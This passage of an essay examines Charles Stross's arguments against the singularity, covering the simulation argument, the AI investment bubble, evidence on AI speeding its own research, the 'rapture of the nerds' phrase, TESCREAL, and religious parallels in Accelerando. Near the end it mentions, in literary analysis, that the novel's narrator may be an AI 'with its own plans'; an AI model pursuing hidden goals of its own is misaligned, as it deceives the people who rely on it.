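The last of Stross's three arguments concerns *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper argues that at least one of three claims is very probably true: almost no civilisation at our stage survives long enough to run detailed simulations of its ancestors, almost none that can run them chooses to, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom reasons that if even a few civilisations run many simulations, most people with experiences like ours are simulated.

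Stross says he cannot disprove that we live in a simulation, and that nobody inside one could. He suspects that anyone able to simulate their ancestors would choose more interesting people than us. He also wonders whether simulating a world that contains genocide would be genocide, which might deter decent simulators.

Hanson replied that it doesn't matter if hardly any of our descendants care about us, because there may be so many of them. In the novel, Manfred's estimate in "Nightfall" allows for about 10^21 minds in a rebuilt solar system. If one in a billion of them each simulated one ancestor, there would be a trillion simulated ancestors. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so the simulated people would outnumber the real ones by more than eight to one. The objection that our descendants wouldn't be interested in simulating us works only if such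 interest is much rarer than one in a billion.

The simulation question is an odd one to include among arguments against a singularity, because whether we live in a simulation has no obvious bearing on whether machines will soon surpass us. Stross may have included it because many of the same people believed both ideas. It fits better with his conclusion that none of the three ideas is much help in "building a good life" and that it would be unwise to expect any of them in his lifetime.

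On this reading, Stross set out to prove less than the essay's title suggests. A commenter on Hanson's post quoted Stross as saying that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", and was just tired of enthusiasts who wanted to know exactly when they could upload themselves. Hanson, on the other side of the debate, also noticed Stross's dislike of the fans, and hoped he would get over it and address the points of disagreement.

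### A bubble due to burst

By 2025 Stross was more dismissive. Commenting on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, he wrote that current AI was "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box". He called it a hype bubble that Silicon Valley "grifters" were inflating to keep credulous investors paying, and was "pretty certain" that it would burst in the next few months. He also mentioned a space opera he had been working on since 2015, whose setting reflects the doubts in his 2011 essay. It has no singularity, uploading or simulated afterlife, and human-level minds cannot build superhuman AI.

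His comment had given no figure, so a reader asked him for a testable version of his claim, such as an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would be a fifth lower in six months. (Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use.) Arnold, who had written the post, agreed that there was a bubble, but pointed out that the crash of internet shares in 2000 did not stop the internet from dominating the market afterwards.

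Stross wrote his comment no later than the end of 2025, and the bubble had still not burst by early October 2026, more than nine months later. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) put it at over $40 billion. Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026).

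Revenue alone can't rule out a bubble, since investors can overpay for a growing business. Valuations are a closer test of Stross's prediction, and they have risen. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a report that the company was seeking money at a valuation well above March's $852 billion.

There are still grounds for his suspicion. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profits, the same share as a year earlier. If customers do not start to profit, some will presumably stop paying. Stross was wrong about the date of the crash, but it may still happen.

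A financial crash would not show whether the machines are intelligent, either. British trains kept running after railway investors lost fortunes in the 1840s.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Stross's denial of any "AI-mediated exponential outburst" has two parts, since progress could be exponential without AI causing it.

Some measures of progress have grown exponentially for years. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times GPT-4's figure after about three years. METR warns that it can't reliably measure much longer times with its tasks. Human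 researchers did most of the work behind this growth, so it counts more clearly against Stross's doubt that progress will be "exponential" than against his doubt that it will be "AI-mediated".

The companies now say that their models do a growing share of the work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

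If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the time, so research would go only about 35% faster. The true gain could be smaller, because the work Claude leads does take time, or larger, if Claude also helps with the rest.

Outside evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam found no clear improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

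For a takeoff to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose each advance takes 50% more work than the one before. If AI makes researchers 35% faster each time, each advance still takes 11% longer to arrive than the last, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If AI made them more than 50% faster each time, the advances would come closer and closer together.

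Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, is consistent with this finding. The best score began to rise faster in 2024, but since then it has gained a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year.

Stross's rejection of a hard takeoff therefore holds for now, but his rejection of a slow one is more doubtful because AI has begun to contribute to its own development, which he did not think anyone would want. Whether a slow takeoff has already started depends partly on what counts as roughly human intelligence, which people disagree about as much as they did in 2011.

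## What does Stross mean by calling the singularity the rapture of the nerds?

Stross borrowed the phrase "rapture of the nerds" and has used it for several things he dislikes. In 2003 he used it to describe an over-excited mood, and later a lazy habit among science-fiction writers and beliefs that readers wrongly thought he held. By 2025 he was arguing that much of Silicon Valley's thinking about the future is Christianity rebuilt by people who no longer believe in God.

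Many evangelical Protestants, especially in the United States, expect an event called the rapture. They believe Christ will take living believers up to meet him in the air, without their dying, and everyone else will stay behind to face years of disaster called the Tribulation. The main biblical source is Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which the Christian dead rise first and the living are then "caught up together with them in the clouds". Most Christians have read this as part of the Second Coming. The Anglo-Irish preacher John Nelson Darby popularised the idea of a separate, earlier rapture in the 1830s. The *Left Behind* novels, which dramatise it, began in 1995 and have sold tens of millions of copies.

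The joke is about clever people who would probably find Darby's timetable absurd but expect a superhuman intelligence to arrive in their lifetimes and save them from dying.

### MacLeod's nerds were right

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, a friend of Stross, usually gets the credit for the phrase. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* quotes a character in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) who calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, already uses the phrase as a synonym for the singularity.

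MacLeod may have picked up the phrase from someone else. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a discussion on the early online community the WELL, Stross said that MacLeod had got it elsewhere. Stross could not remember where, but promised to ask him again.

The people the phrase mocks had a similar joke. The technology business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that Extropians "jokingly refer to this as 'the technorapture'", where "this" is the upheaval they expected by the 2030s. The article came out a year after MacLeod's novel, so it doesn't show which joke came first. Hanson (2000) recommended the novel to the Extropians' mailing list as well written in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, and observed that "people like us are clearly the bad guys".

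The phrase began as a sneer by MacLeod's character at people who have already uploaded themselves near Jupiter. Sullivan (2005) pointed out in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, to readers who liked to quote the line, that the nerds in the book turn out to be right about what they hoped for. They get their rapture, and they are conscious afterwards. Another reader replied that this lasted only until the heroine killed them.

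### What Stross used it for

Stross used the phrase in a Locus interview in August 2003. He said he couldn't tell whether there would be a singularity, but he did not believe the stereotype, which he summed up as "we're all going to cyber-heaven, hallelujah!" He expected the next ten years to be very strange. He pointed out that ten years earlier, hardly anyone would have believed the internet was about to matter to the world economy.

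Stross was also writing comic stories about the idea with the Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow. They published two of these, "Jury Service" and "Appeals Court", together as *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Doctorow (2004) calls it "a title we nicked off of Ken McLeod" in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*.

In 2008 Stross criticized how other writers used the singularity. Orbit Books' *Charles Stross talks to The Guardian* (2008) announced an interview by Damien G. Walter in which he dismissed the idea as "old hat". Canavan's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008) quotes the passage in which Stross complained that writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and added other ideas to it, until the singularity became a substitute for magic and "a placeholder" for MacLeod's rapture. This is a complaint about craft, because a writer who can explain anything by saying "singularity" no longer has to work out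 how one event leads to another.

In a June 2011 essay giving three arguments against the singularity, Stross complained that readers of *Accelerando* took him for "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot". In the passage, which Overcoming Bias quotes, he listed the rapture of the nerds among the beliefs they assumed he held, along with "the uploading of the libertarians".

### The librarian who wanted to raise the dead

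A week or so later he published "Federov's Rapture", about Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian whose followers and successors are known as the Russian cosmists. According to Boing Boing (2011), Fedorov believed that humanity was on its way to perfection and that death was the clearest sign of how far it had to go. Death would be everyone's common enemy, and humanity would defeat it by making all living people immortal and bringing all the dead back to share that immortality. Because this would crowd the Earth, he also wanted people to settle the oceans and outer space.

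Fedorov's ideas strikingly resemble transhumanism, but his reasons were different. Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* quotes a passage from the post in which he is appalled by the lack of love among people. He thought the living had cut themselves off from one another and from the dead, and that children owed their ancestors a resurrection. People who pay to have their own heads frozen do not obviously share those reasons.

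It is also uncertain how much Fedorov influenced any of the Extropians. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky studied in Fedorov's library as a teenager, so a link to space travel is plausible. Genovese goes much further in a book chapter on "dark cosmism", arguing that Fedorov's ideas motivate much of present-day techno-capitalism. The New Atlantis, which has no sympathy for transhumanists, was more careful than Stross. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate an intellectual influence, though it found the similarities interesting in themselves.

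A reader commenting on *Nikolai Fedorov*, a language blog post, wondered whether the resimulated dead in *Accelerando* came from Fedorov. A nearer source is the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that a computer at the end of the universe would bring back everyone who had ever lived. There is a Tipler church in "Tourist", while Fedorov does not appear in the novel, as far as I can tell.

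Stross ended the post by asking whether transhumanism was a secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity", and whether the answer should affect our opinion of it. Readers in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong discussion, thought it obviously should not. One asked whether geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another argued in parody that anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is an antisemite, because the Enlightenment grew out of the Reformation, which Martin Luther started, and Luther hated Jews.

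A third reader said the origin would matter only if modern transhumanists had inherited some particular mistake of Fedorov's. Stross had not named one. He had asserted so little that another reader described the post as a "comment hook", something written to start an enjoyable conversation.

### A Welshman on jury service

The full-length *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) joins the two earlier stories to a new third part. Towards the end of the 21st century, most of the people who wanted to leave their bodies have done so and live in a cloud of computing machinery around the Sun. About a billion people remain on Earth. The minds in the cloud mostly ignore them, but occasionally send down plans for inventions that could wreck whole industries. HuffPost UK's *The Rapture of the Nerds* introduces the hero, Huw, as a "curmudgeonly Welshman" who receives a summons to Tech Jury Service, where he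 and his fellow jurors have to decide which inventions are safe to release. Huw detests technology, but he ends up as an upload himself, pleading for humanity before a court of aliens.

Stross and Doctorow were less hostile to the singularity than their title suggests. On the WELL, Doctorow described the book's attitude as "a kind of measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and said that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters. Stross added that he would find it "kind of cool" if everyone were uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow. He called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", but said he wasn't an optimist either.

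Lebkowsky, who helped lead the discussion, did not think uploading was possible, because even a faithful copy would not continue the original person's existence. He still found the novel's cloud a fairly human place, and more hopeful than the usual story in which a superintelligence stamps on us like bugs.

### TESCREAL

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the target a broader name, TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The last three are newer movements, concerned with reasoning well, giving where it does the most good, and protecting people in the distant future. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's.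 They trace the bundle to 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics and say that the prejudices of eugenics survive in the bundle. Separately, they argue on engineering grounds that nobody can test a system for safety without a definition of what it is supposed to do, and that "general intelligence" has no such definition, so researchers should build systems for specific tasks.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had attacked the acronym in 2023, when it was already circulating, in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They complained that it treats loosely connected people who quarrel with one another as a single movement, and that it leaves out the left-wing tradition of wanting to improve human beings through technology. Hughes is hardly neutral, since he runs IEET and has spent decades promoting that tradition. But the people grouped under the acronym do disagree about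 basic matters. Some are building advanced AI as fast as they can, while others want governments to forbid it.

The claim about eugenics also needs some care. H. G. Wells imagined a world state with a ministry of eugenics. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes the Extropian leader Max More, who wanted parents to choose their children's genes with "no authoritarian government control". Gebru and Torres would call More's version second-wave eugenics, in which individual choices could produce much the same results without a ministry. That worry about consequences is reasonable, but it doesn't show that More had Wells's motives.

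Stross adopted the acronym TESCREAL and added a comparison with religion. On LessWrong in 2025, he described the beliefs it groups together as an attempt by "self-avowed rationalists" to recreate the Christian patterns of their upbringing without God or Jesus. He called it "a re-implementation of Christianity" and said that, as someone raised Jewish, he wanted none of it. He told AFP much the same for the novel's twentieth anniversary, blaming bright, technically minded "former Christians" who had set out to "reinvent religion". In his account, Christianity has always collected ideas from elsewhere and combined them, and TESCREAL does this with ideas about technology.

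This is shaky as biography. Ray Kurzweil's parents were Jewish and raised him in a Unitarian church, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on LessWrong, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. Stross could answer that both men absorbed Christian stories by growing up in a largely Christian country, but by that standard nearly every American would count as a "former Christian".

Stross is returning to the idea in an unfinished space opera, where he explores what would happen if TESCREAL were a pattern for successful evangelical religions in any technological civilisation. Humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an uploaded heaven that, as he told AFP, "nobody's actually built yet".

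### Did the billionaires mistake a story for a plan?

In November 2023 Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", and *Scientific American* published a version of it the next month. The title comes from a joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a company proudly builds a device that a novelist had invented as a warning.

Stross argued that today's technology billionaires grew up on the science fiction of thirty to fifty years ago and are now trying to make it real. His examples included Elon Musk's plans for Mars and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, whose name comes from Neal Stephenson's satirical novel *Snow Crash*. He said science-fiction writers are poor guides for such projects because they are entertainers who have to sell books to an audience with fixed expectations. They do not test whether the futures they describe would work or be pleasant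 to live in.

The genre's ideology had also worried him for some time. On the WELL in 2012, he listed what he saw as the unspoken beliefs of traditional science fiction: that progress through science always makes things better, that empty territory is there to be taken, and that humans are the high point of creation. For the last, he referred readers to the verse in Genesis that gives humans dominion over the animals. He thought this ideology "deeply conservative". A billionaire who takes such fiction as a blueprint for building rockets would also be adopting its religious assumptions.

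There is good evidence that the books had an influence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called Iain Banks's Culture novels the best picture of life after general AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has cited one of them, *The Player of Games*. Banks was a socialist, and nobody in the Culture needs money, so these readers have been selective about what they took from the novels. But people can admire a fictional society without treating it as a plan. A company may launch rockets because its founder read about Mars at twelve, and still have a real business launching satellites for paying customers.

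Stross's apology also covers his own work, which may have helped convert some of the people he mocks. In *There and Back Again*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci argues that *Accelerando* makes radical visions of the future seem normal and "thereby encourages belief" in uploading, the singularity and an economy without scarcity. A reader on LessWrong thought fiction of this kind had helped create pockets of "near-messianic believers" in the 2000s, and suspected this was one reason Stross stopped writing it.

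### Doctrine by doctrine

Stross has never set the comparison out in full, but it is easy to do.

| Christian belief | Technological counterpart | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| The rapture takes living believers to heaven | People upload themselves before their bodies fail | The original may still die when the copy wakes |
| God raises the dead | Engineers revive frozen people or rebuild them from records | They cannot recover information that no longer exists |
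| The saved live for ever in heaven | Uploads live for ever in a simulation | Somebody has to own and power the computer |
| The end times bring disaster, then a new world | A takeoff brings either extinction or abundance | The outcome depends partly on what people build |

Others have added to the list. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* finds the stages of an apocalypse in stories of AI doom: disgust with the present world, a prophecy, and a time of trials that only the worthy survive. Broderick (2012), who calls the singularity "the Spike", asks whether it might be a secular mixture of the Apocalypse and the Second Coming.

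The singularity even has a counterpart to religious rules of conduct. In 2005 Doctorow interviewed Kurzweil, who had just co-written a health guide subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever", for *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*. Doctorow wrote that the singularity had "all the trappings of spirituality", in that those who keep themselves pure will survive to see the day when the flesh falls away and the soul becomes immortal.

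To use the comparison as an argument, a critic has to claim that the two beliefs are similar because people inherited the pattern from Christianity, not because the evidence led them there. But a simpler explanation for the similarity is that people everywhere would like not to die. Gilgamesh was looking for eternal life many centuries before Christianity, and any answer to that wish will include some way of surviving and somewhere to live.

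Only a few narrower features really recall the rapture, namely the suddenness, the nearness, and the removal of a whole population at once. Sullivan called this version the "Technorapture" and separated it from several milder ideas also called the singularity. In the technorapture, something grows exponentially for a few hours and everyone on Earth is uploaded. One milder idea is only that people will learn to raise their own intelligence, with large consequences. Sullivan thought it quite reasonable to reject the technorapture but much harder to rule out this milder idea. Kurzweil told Doctorow that the change would be "gradual, smooth", with people slowly merging with their tools, so the insult fits his views on timing less well than his views on immortality.

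### Can a religion-shaped belief be true?

The standard reply is that a belief can resemble a religious one and still be correct. A reader in *The Cult of Kurzweil*, another LessWrong discussion, said that if the singularity counted as a religion, no other religion had "a plausible mechanism of action". Singularity Utopia (2011) went further in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calling the singularity the opposite of religion because believing in it requires confidence in human ability rather than in the supernatural.

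That second reply is weak, because confidence in human ability can be as blind as any other kind. The point about mechanism is better, because one can check each part of a mechanism, as Doctorow did with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil had proposed using evolutionary programs to find a working model of a scanned brain. Such programs need a test for choosing the best candidates, and Doctorow asked how a machine could tell which of a trillion models was most like a conscious mind. Kurzweil admitted that the earlier book contained "a sleight of hand" there and said the new one dealt with it in depth. He also gave a date, unlike the Gospel of Matthew, which says that no one knows the day or the hour. He expected to have reverse-engineered the brain in about twenty years. Twenty-one years later nobody has, so he was wrong about the date.

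A paper by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord accused believers in the singularity of fideism, the view that faith needs no support from reason. In an exchange under the Fedorov post, a reader objected that most singularitarians think they need evidence and think they have it, and that "the worst they can be is wrong".

He is a little too easy on them. The comparison is a useful reminder that people can sincerely want evidence and still judge it less strictly when they like the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hopeful idea has a 90% chance of attracting a devoted following if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false, because people enjoy believing it either way. Someone who gave the idea a 10% chance of being true should raise that to only about 14% on learning that it has such a following. Believers' enthusiasm is therefore very weak evidence for the idea. But it doesn't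 count against the idea either, and neither does their fear of death.

If hope of escaping death drives predictions of the singularity, forecasters should tend to choose dates within their own lifetimes. A participant in the WELL discussion quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, who said that people who predict a utopia always predict that it will happen before they die. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) tested this on 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no sign that forecasters were fitting the date to their own life expectancy. Over a third of the forecasts fell between 15 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them. This looks more like a habit of guessing than a hope of salvation, but it gives little reason to trust the forecasts.

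The religious label also encourages people to accept or reject AI, uploading and the resurrection of the dead together, though the three have very different amounts of evidence behind them. Machines can now do a great deal that Stross did not expect in 2011, but uploading a person is about as remote as it was then. Believers who treat progress in AI as a promise of the other two are reasoning like followers of a creed, as are sceptics who dismiss AI because the other two sound religious.

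Raymond Arnold asked Stross on LessWrong how someone could model the future and prepare for it sensibly without Stross seeing it as recreating Christianity. Stross replied that he was "something of a skeptic", then discussed the AI bubble and his next novel. It's a pity he didn't answer, because if no serious forecast about superhuman machines could escape the comparison, we can't use it to distinguish careful forecasters from credulous ones.

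### Boris and Su Ang

Characters in *Accelerando* have the same quarrel. In "Router", the uploaded crew argue about whether the singularity has happened, and Boris calls the idea religious junk, a "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". Su Ang is hurt, reminds him that they are all uploads on a starship, and asks how he can call a fundamental change in the human condition nonsense. "Router" appeared in *Asimov's* in September 2002, before the *Locus* interview.

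She has the better of it, for the same reason as MacLeod's nerds. Boris is complaining about the rapture after being raptured.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Stross plays with the doctrine by putting the devout among the people left behind by the great change. They sit in hill forts behind "fundamentalist firewalls", "mumbling prayers and cursing the ungodly meddlers". The narrator announces that on the other side of the change "Death is abolished, life is triumphant", which sounds much like Paul on the resurrection. Those left behind cannot check this, and if the narrator is Aineko, the claim comes from a machine with its own plans.

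In "Nightfall," Sadeq, the novel's most serious believer, wakes in a simulated Islamic paradise full of beautiful women. He decides that the women aren't conscious and that the place is more likely a trap than a reward. His faith gives him a standard for paradise, which this one fails to meet, and he examines the simulation more strictly than any of the book's atheists examine one.

Geraci's claim that the novel encourages belief is plausible, since nearly everything the Extropians hoped for works in it. Stephens (2015) takes the opposite view in *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on the idea as ideology, and counts Stross among the writers who examine the singularity as a metaphor. Both readings are possible because the technology in the novel works but does not bring salvation. The novel gives readers little reason to look forward to the rapture, because the uploads go bankrupt,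 the dead come back without a right to their own names, and the nearest thing to a god is a cat that breeds people as a hobby.
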